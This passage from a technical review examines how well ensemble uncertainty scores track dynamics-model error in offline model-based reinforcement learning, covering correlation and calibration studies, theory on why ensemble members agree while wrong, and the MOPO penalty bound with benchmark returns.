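The replay test was new and resembled offline training more closely. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside each model without any penalty, for 500 rounds from several random starts. They compared the return the model predicted with the return the policy actually earned, and selected the five policies that exploited the model most. Then they generated rollouts with those policies, loaded every state and action into the physics simulator, and recorded the true next state. A model can produce states that no real robot could be in, but the simulator handled nearly all of them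 after they clipped extreme values.

The table shows each score's rank correlation with the squared error in the next state, followed by its linear correlation. The figures are averages over all datasets for the robot, using 12 random seeds.

| Score | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted standard deviation | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
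| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Total ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

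The maximum predicted standard deviation ranks errors reasonably well, even though it leaves out the members' means. The total ensemble standard deviation has a higher rank correlation in every column, by 0.03 to 0.08. The rank correlations of the first four scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.03 across seeds, so the difference is probably real on these two robots. The maximum also has the lowest linear correlation of those four in every column, because its high values bunch together.

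On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation fell from 0.78 on other policies' data to 0.58 on the replayed rollouts for the maximum, and from 0.82 to 0.61 for the total standard deviation. Both scores therefore correlated less well with the errors that matter most in offline training. Neither correlation fell on Hopper. The averages don't show why HalfCheetah differed. The scores may have missed the errors that HalfCheetah policies exploit, or the errors on the replayed rollouts may have varied less in size, which lowers a correlation even when a score is just as good.

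The rank correlations for the total standard deviation and the total variance differ by up to 0.02. They would be identical if one score were the square of the other. The difference suggests that the code combines the predicted quantities differently for the two scores.

In another transfer test, Lu and colleagues replaced the squared error with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state. The rank correlation of the maximum predicted standard deviation rose to 0.87 on HalfCheetah and 0.81 on Hopper, and that of the total standard deviation rose to 0.93 and 0.89. These figures overstate how well the two scores track prediction error. The negative log-likelihood includes the logarithm of the predicted standard deviation, so a score built from that standard deviation is partly correlated with itself. The rank correlation of the pairwise difference, which ignores the predicted standard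 deviations, hardly rose.

All these results concern ranking. Lu and colleagues did not check whether any score had the right size, because the weight λ rescales it anyway. They also trained the exploitative policies without a penalty, so none of the replayed rollouts come from policies that have learned to keep the score low. The best number of ensemble members for computing the score depended on the robot, the data and the formula.

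### Large errors and unfamiliar inputs

Lu and colleagues found that errors within a single rollout often came in spikes, after which the model could predict accurately again. They therefore also tested how well the scores detected the largest errors and the inputs furthest from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest record. The table gives the results for the maximum predicted standard deviation, averaged over both robots.

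| Share that counts as large | Error: area under the curve | Error: average precision | Distance: area under the curve | Distance: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.16 |

The maximum predicted standard deviation detects the largest tenth of errors well and the most distant tenth of inputs less well. The total ensemble standard deviation shows the same pattern, with areas of 0.90 and 0.79. The average precision of 0.20 in the last row is far above the 0.01 expected from guessing, but it still means roughly four out of five alarms were false.

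Lu and colleagues conclude that these scores track model error more closely than they track distance from the data. In one Hopper rollout, the predictions were badly wrong at a point where the states resembled the training data, but accurate at another where the states were unfamiliar. A penalty that tracks error lets a policy use unfamiliar states where the model is accurate, whereas a penalty on distance would steer the policy away from them.

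The contrast is much weaker at the extremes, where the area is 0.89 for the most distant 1% of inputs and 0.92 for the largest 1% of errors. Distance and error may be linked, since Lu and colleagues noticed that rollouts tended to move far from the data after a spike in error.

*Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains dynamics models in a way that protects the people whose data they use, but makes the models less accurate. Because Lu and colleagues found that the scores correlate with model error, the paper argues that existing scores are also suitable for this extra error. That is a plausible guess, but the 2021 tests didn't include models trained this way.

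### Comparisons since 2024

Benechehab and colleagues checked the size of the predicted uncertainty on held-out records from four Hopper datasets. For each recorded outcome, they calculated the fraction of the predicted distribution below it. If the predicted distributions are correct, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the fractions and that of an even spread, so 0 is ideal.

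The ensemble's statistic was between 0.19 and 0.23. A single Gaussian network scored between 0.12 and 0.15 on the three datasets where it was tested, and a network that predicts the quantities one after another, using the earlier ones as inputs, scored between 0.06 and 0.13. The ensemble's fractions clustered around 0.5, so outcomes fell too close to the middle of its predictions and its stated uncertainty was too large. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member already had the right variance, so adding the variance of the means made the total too wide. The ambiguity decomposition predicts this double counting.

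Singh found the opposite fault on ANYmal D, where the estimated uncertainty was far too small. The two results are compatible. Singh measured only the disagreement among members that share most of their layers and compared it with error accumulated over rollouts, whereas Benechehab and colleagues measured the full mixture, including the predicted variances, one step ahead on familiar data. Even in their study, the ranking changed with the horizon, and after ten steps the ensemble had the best calibration on two of the four datasets.

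Tangsali and colleagues compared two uncertainty estimates on simulations of air flow around cars. The first came from an ensemble of five members that predicted no variances, so its score measured only their disagreement. The second came from a network whose last layer was a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty depends on the distance from training examples. This network also learned a variance from its residuals, much as a Gaussian network does, and that variance made up nearly all of its total uncertainty. Because the simulations are deterministic, Tangsali and colleagues interpret the learned variance as the model's own error.

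The researchers trained both on one body style, the fastback, and then tested them on other fastbacks and on estate cars.

| | Ensemble disagreement | Total with learned variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with error, fastbacks | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Coverage of the 95% interval, fastbacks | 68% | 90% |
| Area under the curve, telling estates from fastbacks | 0.88 | 0.72 |

The total uncertainty, which included the learned variance, was better at finding errors and estimating their size, while disagreement was better at recognising unfamiliar cars. The result on errors supports using a predicted variance as a measure of misfit in deterministic problems, though the two methods differ in more than the source of their uncertainty. Both were close to chance on notchbacks, a body style nearer to the fastback. On estates, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35% but its disagreement rose by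 only 11%, so disagreement understated the increase in error.

Results were worse for a crash simulation in the same study. Two of seven held-out crashes had errors 3.5 times as large as those of the other five, but their total uncertainty, including the learned variance, was no higher. Although the test did not include an ensemble, it shows that a learned variance can fail on the hardest cases even when the range of designs stays the same.

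### Systems with noise

The 2021 tests used deterministic simulators, where a high predicted variance is a sign of misfit. In a noisy system, the same score may give a very different ranking.

The maximum predicted standard deviation can rank inputs incorrectly by prediction error when their noise levels differ. Suppose a well-trained ensemble predicts the means exactly at one input, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0, but is off by 0.5 at another, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best predicted standard deviations are 1.0 and $\sqrt{0.01+0.25}=0.51$, so the maximum predicted standard deviation penalises the first input about twice as much, even though the predicted means are wrong only at the second. Without the noise, the values would be 0 and 0.5, and the ranking would be correct.

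More data would correct the means at the second input but would not remove the penalty at the first. A penalty on noise may suit an engineer who wants a robot to avoid unpredictable outcomes, but it will lower the average reward, because the policy will avoid noisy situations even where the model is accurate.

Lu and colleagues' correlations are therefore no evidence that the maximum works in noisy systems. They point out that research on offline model-based learning had studied only deterministic environments, and say their tests can be applied to noisy ones. However, the error measure would have to change, because a single next state from a noisy simulator contains noise, and the maximum could correlate well with the squared error just by predicting that noise. A tester would have to repeat each step from the same state and average the results to isolate the misfit. If the noise has a standard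 deviation of 1.0, the average of 100 repeats still has a standard error of 0.1.

McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, tested ensembles on El Niño forecasting, a noisy problem. Each ensemble had 100 networks, which predicted the probabilities of four states of the tropical Pacific up to 24 months ahead. Because the networks gave probabilities instead of a mean and a variance, they measured predicted noise by how evenly each network spread its probabilities, averaged over the networks. They measured disagreement by the variance of the probabilities between networks.

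One ensemble was trained on simulated climate for 1850 to 1949. On other simulations of the same period, it predicted more noise in cases where El Niño is known to be hard to forecast, such as across the northern spring, and its accuracy was low in the same cases. Predicted noise was a good indicator of outcome error, but a penalty on it would treat those spring forecasts as untrustworthy even though the predicted probabilities were well calibrated.

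When McAfee and Barnes applied the ensemble to simulations of a warmer future, its errors and disagreement both grew. Predicted noise barely changed overall, and it fell slightly for forecasts more than about ten months ahead. Disagreement was therefore the better warning that conditions had changed. But it rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific started in, even though forecasts that started from La Niña, the cool phase, deteriorated most.

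## When ensemble members agree and are wrong

Disagreement can indicate an error only if the members make different errors. They share their data, architecture and loss, so they often make the same errors. Tangsali and colleagues warn that strongly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even where their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### Errors that every member makes

In the cubic example, suppose the training points stop at $x=4$ and the members use ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through unchanged. The output of such a network is made of straight pieces, so it eventually continues in a straight line outside the training data. The cubic has a slope of 48 at $x=4$. A member that continues at that slope predicts $64+96=160$ at $x=6$, where the true value is 216. If the members' slopes vary around 48 with a standard deviation of 2, their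 predictions at $x=6$ have a standard deviation of 4. The ensemble mean is then 56 too low, which is 14 times the disagreement.

Adding more members would not reveal the error. Each training run produces one of the functions possible with this data, design and training method, and disagreement estimates how widely those functions spread. Five members might give an estimate of 3 or 5, and five hundred would give an estimate very close to 4, still far below the error of 56.

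The members in this example share a gap in the data and a tendency to extrapolate in straight lines. Flawed records also lead members to agree on wrong predictions. If a sensor reads two degrees too high, every member learns the offset, and the predictions will look accurate on held-out records from that sensor because they have the same offset. Bootstrapping cannot add records from beyond $x=4$ or from a better sensor. The loss can also cause shared errors, since the ordinary Gaussian loss gives badly fitted points little weight in every member.

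### An exact formula for linear regression

For linear models, an exact formula gives how much ensemble members disagree where data are missing. In the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) considers a model that predicts $x^\top w$ and has more weights than training records, so many settings of the weights fit the records exactly. Each member starts from random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$ and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error until it fits the data.

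That slope is always a combination of the training inputs, so training changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. In every other direction the weights keep their starting values. The variance of the members' predictions at a query $x_\star$ is therefore

$$\alpha^2\,\|P x_\star\|^2,$$

where $Px_\star$ is the part of the query that lies outside the span of the training inputs.

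Suppose a model has two inputs, with true weights 3 and 2, and is trained on a single record with input (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves the first weight to 3 in every ensemble member and never changes the second. The table gives the predictions of a large ensemble, with disagreement measured as a standard deviation.

| Query | True value | Ensemble mean | Disagreement, α = 0.1 | Disagreement, α = 1 |
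|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 7 | 3 | 0.2 | 2 |

Disagreement ranks the three queries correctly because it grows with the input that the data did not cover. But its size also depends on $\alpha$, which the engineer chooses and the data do not determine. At the last query, the error is 20 times the disagreement when $\alpha=0.1$ and twice the disagreement when $\alpha=1$.

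Even the ranking of queries by disagreement can be wrong when the data leave several directions uncovered. Suppose there is a third input whose true weight is 0 and whose value in the training record is also 0. The members then disagree by $3\alpha$ at the query (1, 0, 3), where their average is exactly right, and by less at (1, 2, 0), where their average is off by 4.

To compare disagreement with a correct posterior, Young supposes that the true weights come from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior variance at the query is then $\tau^2\|Px_\star\|^2$, so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Young trained ensembles of 256 members on a problem with 60 weights and 20 records, with starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variances matched the formula for ensemble variance with a median error of 1.9% and equalled the posterior variance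 only where $\alpha=\tau$.

The formula holds only when the outcomes are noiseless, training continues until the fit is exact, and there is no penalty on the size of the weights. With enough training, even a small penalty shrinks the second weight to zero in every member, so the disagreement at (1, 2) vanishes while the error stays near 4.

The argument partly carries over to Gaussian ensembles. The Gaussian loss divides by the predicted variance, which changes the length of each record's slope but not its direction. A linear mean and a separate linear output for the log-variance would therefore both keep their starting weights in directions the records don't cover. The maximum predicted standard deviation would then also depend on the starting weights in those directions.

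### Very wide networks

A sufficiently wide neural network behaves during training almost as if it were linear in its weights. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) shows that, in the limit of infinite width, the trained network equals its random initial function plus a correction from *kernel regression*, which predicts at a new input by weighting the training outcomes by how closely their inputs resemble it. The order of the data and the training time no longer matter, so members trained on the same records differ only because of their starting weights. This makes Young's formula plausible as a rough guide to very wide networks. The weights of narrower networks move further from their starting values, and the formula may describe those networks poorly.

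Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study another simplified network, in which the early layers stay random and only the last layer trains. The last layer's weights start at zero, so they add no initial noise to the predictions, and the members differ only in their random early layers. When the early layers give each member more random features than there are training records, the average prediction of infinitely many members equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's.

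Disagreement then measures how much the prediction would change with a larger network. If the members are all very wide already, they will nearly agree everywhere, including where the infinitely wide model is badly wrong.

Earlier theory gave more support to ensembles as uncertainty estimates. If the random features are Gaussian, the ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, which many researchers treat as the standard for uncertainty estimates. Dern and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic for ReLU features, because a few of a feature's values determine the rest. Their results are exact without a penalty on the weights and approximate with a small one. In experiments on Californian house prices, large ensembles of real networks also came close to a single large network once the members were big enough, although the change was more gradual than in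 the simplified model.

Ensemble members can have different weights and still make the same predictions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. A large network can also replace one unit with two that produce the same combined output. For example, two units whose weights are all $\sqrt{0.5}$ can replace a unit with input and output weights of 1, because each contributes half the output. Rügamer (2026) shows in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* that uncertainty about the weights can therefore persist with unlimited data, even when the function is known exactly and the predictive variance is zero.

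Rügamer also identifies a case in which ensemble members agree and are correct. If a network with one hidden layer can represent the true function and has no spare units, then with unlimited data the posterior spreads evenly over the reorderings of a single best set of weights. A deep ensemble ends up with the same distribution, so all its members compute the true function.

### Graph networks that learn the same function

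Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, found trained networks that had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They studied *graph neural networks*, which make predictions about linked items, such as the atoms of a molecule or the points of a road network. In the kind they used, each item, or *node*, repeatedly combines its own data with its neighbours'. They trained ordinary ensembles of five networks on eight datasets, four for classification and four for regression. The regression networks had a variance output and were trained with the Gaussian loss.

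The worst result came from PEMS, a dataset of traffic speeds on a road network. The table compares five methods, and lower values are better in both columns. The constant Gaussian uses the mean and variance of the training data for every prediction.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
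| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speed more accurately than a constant prediction did, but its predicted variances were so small that its likelihood was much worse. Adding four networks to the first barely reduced the overconfidence. The Bayesian version, which learns a distribution over the weights of one network, did much better with the same type of model, so the architecture alone does not explain the failure.

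On the other three regression datasets, the ensemble beat both the constant and the single network on likelihood. Calibration error, for which 0 is ideal, did not always improve.

| Dataset | Negative log-likelihood, single | Negative log-likelihood, ensemble | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
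| QM9 (5% sample) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.568 | 0.595 |

Vieira and colleagues report that their regression ensembles typically assigned test outcomes about 5% more likelihood than a single network did, and 14% more in the best case. Reported gains in earlier computer vision work were around 20%. To find out where the gains came from, they kept the ensemble's mean but left the disagreement out of its variance. On Artnetviews and QM9 the likelihood was almost unchanged, so nearly all the improvement came from averaging the means. The variance of the means was well below the average predicted variance on every regression dataset. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five.

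Vieira and colleagues call this *epistemic collapse*. To check whether the members had also learned similar weights, they averaged the weights of several members into one network. The averaged network generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that the members had learned nearly the same function with different weights.

They also tested two datasets under distribution shift, training on nodes whose neighbours had few links to each other and testing on nodes whose neighbours had many. On Artnetviews, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%. This is consistent with the members still agreeing as their errors grew, though a small likelihood gain is only indirect evidence of agreement.

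Their explanation is that combining data from neighbours makes predictions smooth across the graph, which limits how far members can disagree. Let $\rho$ be the average, over members, of the total squared difference between neighbouring predictions. If every member fits the known nodes exactly, the variance of the predictions, summed over all nodes, satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

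$E_{\min}$ is the smallest total squared difference an exact fit can have. $\lambda$ is smaller when some nodes are poorly connected to the known ones.

For example, suppose three nodes in a row have known values 0 and 2 at the ends, and each member predicts $1+e$ in the middle, where $e$ averages zero over the members. The total squared difference between neighbours is $(1+e)^2+(1-e)^2 = 2+2e^2$. If this averages 2.5 over the members, the average of $e^2$ is 0.25, so the members' standard deviation in the middle is 0.5. The bound gives the same variance, with $\rho=2.5$, $E_{\min}=2$ and $\lambda=2$. None of these numbers depends on the true middle value, which could be 1 or 50.

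The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\rho$ is small in a trained network, and it doesn't account for the details of training. It also doesn't imply that ordinary networks agree this closely. On a chain of 100 nodes, the ordinary networks in an ensemble disagreed freely between the known nodes, while graph networks disagreed less and the deeper ones hardly at all. Most dynamics models are not graph networks, so the effect may differ in size for them. But any design that strongly favours certain functions can limit disagreement in the same way, as ReLU networks do when they extrapolate the cubic.

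### Agreement on a cautious prediction

Members can also agree because they have all learned that the data cannot determine the answer. In Young's example, the labels in region 0 are independent fair coin flips, and the labels in region 1 all equal the result of one hidden flip. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

The training data contain no information about the hidden flip, however many records there are. Someone who knew the result of the flip could predict the label perfectly, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. In a noisier version, labels in region 1 match the hidden flip only 90% of the time.

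Young measures uncertainty by *entropy*, in units called nats. A fair coin flip has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, and a 90–10 prediction has 0.325. In the noisy version, the total uncertainty about a label is 0.693, of which 0.325 is noise, so the epistemic part is 0.368. The corresponding measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If half the members predicted as if the hidden flip was heads and half as if it was tails, the first half would give heads a probability of 90% and the second half 10%. Their disagreement would equal the epistemic part, 0.368.

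Training to convergence does not produce such an ensemble. Young trained ensembles of eight small classifiers on a stream of new tasks. Each task had its own hidden flip and a label from region 1 to predict. The inputs contained no information about the flip, so predicting 50% gave the lowest average loss, and every member moved towards that prediction. Disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368.

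The general theorem assumes that the network can represent the best prediction, that this prediction is unique, and that training reaches it from any starting point. These assumptions best suit models trained across many related tasks. An ensemble trained on one fixed dataset is closer to the linear case, where many functions fit the data equally well and members disagree because their starting weights differ. Young places most practical ensembles between these two cases.

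Unlike the members that extrapolate the cubic, the members in this experiment make the best available prediction, 50%. Their total uncertainty of 0.693 nats is also correct, but nearly all of it now wrongly counts as noise. In a Gaussian version where the true value is −1 or +1 with equal chance, each converged member would predict a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Disagreement would be zero, but the maximum predicted standard deviation would match the error.

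This favours scores that include the predicted variance, but only if the training data includes outcomes from that region. Young's classifiers learned to predict 50% because their training data included labels from region 1 in thousands of other tasks. A dynamics model trained on one fixed dataset has no outcomes for movements that the dataset doesn't contain. The formal proof also requires the measure of disagreement to have an upper limit, and the variance of unrestricted regression means has none.

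### Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty

In 2017, Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Researchers usually measure it by how much knowing the true process would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. In the two-region example without noise, this measure gives 0.693 nats, but a million more records from region 0 would not reduce it. Young concludes that the definition and the measure are inconsistent.

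A single record from region 1 would remove all the uncertainty. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data from the same source can remove and the part that requires a different source. With a walking robot, recording more of the same gait can remove the first part, but removing the second requires recording a new gait.

If a small share of the training records come from region 1, enough data will reveal the hidden flip, but the amount needed grows as that share shrinks. In the noisy version, if one record in 20,000 comes from region 1, a dataset of 10,000 records contains half a record from that region on average. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty then remains.

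More data from the same source can increase the epistemic term. Young compared two possible processes that behave identically within the range of the data but vary by different amounts outside it. As the number of records inside the range grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic term at a point just outside it rose by about 25%. The extra records made each process's prediction at that point more precise but didn't show which process was true, so finding that out became more valuable.

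One could object that "enough data" was always meant to include data from elsewhere. Young accepts that this reading removes the contradiction, but argues that common practice follows the narrower one. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and some researchers validate an estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows. Young credits earlier researchers with observing that where uncertainty comes from and whether data can reduce it are separate questions. The objection therefore weakens the claim about the definition more than the practical warning.

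### When ensembles approximate a posterior

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue for ordinary ensembles. They start from a version of the bootstrap that gives every training record a random weight and fits a separate model for each set of weights. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the disagreement among these models approaches the epistemic uncertainty under the true posterior. They then split this disagreement into a part due to the weighting of the data and a part due to random seeds, which set the models' initial parameters and the data order.

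Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks: two sets of everyday photographs, one of skin lesions and one of news articles. The part due to the data was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to seeds. The disagreement of an ordinary ensemble, in which only the seeds vary, was 0.83 to 0.94 times as large as the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. By these figures, an ordinary ensemble captured very roughly 54% to 78% of the full bootstrap estimate. For regression, they cite a study by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) that also found training randomness to be the larger part in many cases.

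Jain and Bates's proof assumes that each model reaches the exact maximum-likelihood fit and that the data determine its parameters. If both held, different seeds would give the same predictions, and the whole estimate would come from the data. In the experiments, most of it came from the seeds, so the proof does not cover the part that ordinary ensembles measure. Jain and Bates acknowledge that some of their assumptions are doubtful for neural networks, and that the link to the posterior may be weaker with little data. Their theorem is consistent with Young's example, because no amount of data from region 0 determines the hidden flip.

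Other methods deliberately make the starting randomness represent a prior. In the linear example, the ensemble matched the posterior when its starting weights had the same spread as the prior. *Randomised prior functions*, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, add a fixed random network to each member's trainable one. Training adjusts only the trainable network so that the sum of the two fits the data. Away from the data, the fixed networks can keep the members' predictions different. The engineer explicitly sets the scale of the fixed networks to reflect how much the true function might vary.

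A problem with a single weight shows what anchored training, which pulls each member towards its own draw from the prior, needs to work. Suppose the outcome is $y=w+n$, where the noise $n$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior for $w$ has mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. Each member draws an anchor $w_0$ from the prior, adds its own simulated noise $\epsilon$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the outcome, and minimises

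$$\frac{(y+\epsilon-w)^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{(w-w_0)^2}{\tau^2}.$$

The solution is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2(y+\epsilon)+\sigma^2w_0}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Over many members, its mean is $\tau^2y/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ and its variance is

$$\frac{\tau^4\sigma^2+\sigma^4\tau^2}{(\tau^2+\sigma^2)^2}=\frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

These are the posterior mean and variance. With $\sigma=\tau=1$, the members have a standard deviation of 0.71. Without the simulated noise it would be 0.5, so the ensemble would be overconfident. The match is exact for fully trained linear models with Gaussian noise of known size, but only approximate for ordinary networks.

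An ensemble can represent its posterior accurately and still make badly wrong predictions if the prior is wrong. In the two-input example, the true second weight is 2. If the engineer chooses a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1, anchored members at the query (1, 2) will differ by only about 0.2, while their average is off by 4. The prior made a weight of 2 almost impossible, and the data did not correct it.

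Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, vary the training objective as well as the starting weights. They argue that disagreement from random starts mainly reflects the randomness of training, so they train each member for a different amount of distribution shift. At every step, one member learns only from the half of the batch with the largest losses, another from the whole batch, and the rest from shares in between. They reason that hard cases may come from small groups that will be more common when the model is used. In their classification tests, these ensembles recognised unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary ensembles did.

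The method would need care in noisy regression, where many of the largest losses come from noise. It also only changes how much each existing record counts, so in the cubic example every member would still have to extrapolate from points at or below $x=4$.

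## Using the number as a penalty while a policy is optimised against it

An error that every ensemble member shares may do little harm if it affects only a few inputs. But a policy in training can make those inputs common, because its actions help determine which states the rollouts reach. The argument for MOPO's penalty on the maximum predicted standard deviation depends on a proof that relates the model's error at each step to its error in the total reward.

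### From one-step errors to the total return

Suppose a policy $\pi$ takes its first $j$ steps in the learned model and all later steps in the real environment. Let $W_j$ be its expected total reward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, for a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. $W_0$ is the true return $\eta(\pi)$, because no step uses the model. $W_\infty$ is the return in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$. The gap between them is a sum of small changes:

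$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(W_{j+1}-W_j\big).$$

$W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both use the model for the first $j$ steps, and both use the real environment after step $j+1$. In between, $W_{j+1}$ takes the next state from the model, while $W_j$ takes it from the real environment. Let $V(s')$ be the total reward that the policy would collect in the real environment from state $s'$ onwards. Then

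$$W_{j+1}-W_j=\gamma^{\,j+1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_j,a_j)\big],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s_j$ and $a_j$ come from a rollout in the model. The whole gap in return is therefore a discounted sum of one-step errors. Errors that build up over a rollout need no separate term, because the sum already runs over the states that the model's earlier mistakes led to.

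Nobody can compute $G$, because $V$ depends on the real environment. But suppose $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. Then $G$ is at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. If a score $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than that distance, setting $\lambda=\gamma L$ gives

$$\eta(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi),\qquad \epsilon(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(s_j,a_j)\big].$$

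The right-hand side is the return in the model when every reward is $r-\lambda u$. For example, if $\gamma=0.99$, $L=5$ and the score is 0.01 at every step, then $\lambda=4.95$ and $\epsilon=0.01/(1-0.99)=1$, so a policy that earns 60 in the model will earn at least 55.05 in reality.

Yu and colleagues prefer to assume only that rewards are bounded. This assumption replaces $L$ with the largest possible total reward and the Wasserstein distance with total variation. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the proof then requires a λ of 99. In their benchmark experiments, they tuned λ and used values between 0.5 and 5.

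### What the proof guarantees

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return in the model. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat\eta(\hat\pi)-\lambda\epsilon(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon(\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon(\pi).$$

The first step is the lower bound above, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return. The third step subtracts the penalty a second time because the model may underestimate the return of $\pi$.

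Suppose one policy has a true return of 100 and a total penalty $\lambda\epsilon$ of 2, while a bolder one has a true return of 120 and a total penalty of 15. Subtracting twice the penalty from each return gives lower bounds of 96 and 90, so the learned policy will earn at least 96. It may earn more, but a return near 120 is not guaranteed. The policy that recorded the data should have a small total penalty, since the model was trained on the states it visits, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that policy.

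The proof requires the score to bound the error at every state and action, which Yu and colleagues did not show for theirs. For a single policy, the inequality needs the bound to hold only on average over that policy's rollouts. But nobody knows in advance which policy training will select, so the score has to be large enough for every policy that training might reach. Even a few underestimates can violate this requirement, because one of those policies might spend all its time where the score is too small.

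The theorem also assumes full-length rollouts and an optimiser that finds the best policy. On the benchmark datasets, MOPO's rollouts lasted one or five steps.

### Returns with and without the penalty

Yu and colleagues compared several penalties on halfcheetah-jump, where the maximum and the mean predicted standard deviation had performed about equally well. They also used ant-angle, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run at an angle of 30 degrees, although it ran straight ahead in the data. The "mixed" dataset holds everything a HalfCheetah policy did during part of its training. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over six training runs.

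| Penalty | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle | HalfCheetah, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted standard deviation | 4,016.6 ± 144 | 2,530.9 ± 137 | 6,405.8 ± 35 |
| Disagreement | 3,577.3 ± 461 | 2,256.0 ± 288 | 6,448.7 ± 115 |
| None | −980.8 ± 5,625 | 18.6 ± 49 | 6,409.1 ± 429 |
| True prediction error | 3,818.6 ± 136 | not available | 6,984.0 ± 148 |

On the two tasks that required new behaviour, the penalty made a very large difference. On halfcheetah-jump, the best recorded trajectory would have earned 1,808.6, and the policy trained with the maximum predicted standard deviation as its penalty earned more than twice that. On the mixed data, the penalty made the results more consistent but left the average almost unchanged.

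The size of the penalty's benefit on halfcheetah-jump is uncertain. The unpenalised average of −980.8 has a standard error of about 2,300, based on a standard deviation of 5,625 over six runs. MBPO, the unpenalised method that MOPO extends, averaged 2,971.4 ± 1,262 on the same task over three runs. The gain from the penalty is therefore about 5,000 over the first baseline and about 1,000 over MBPO.

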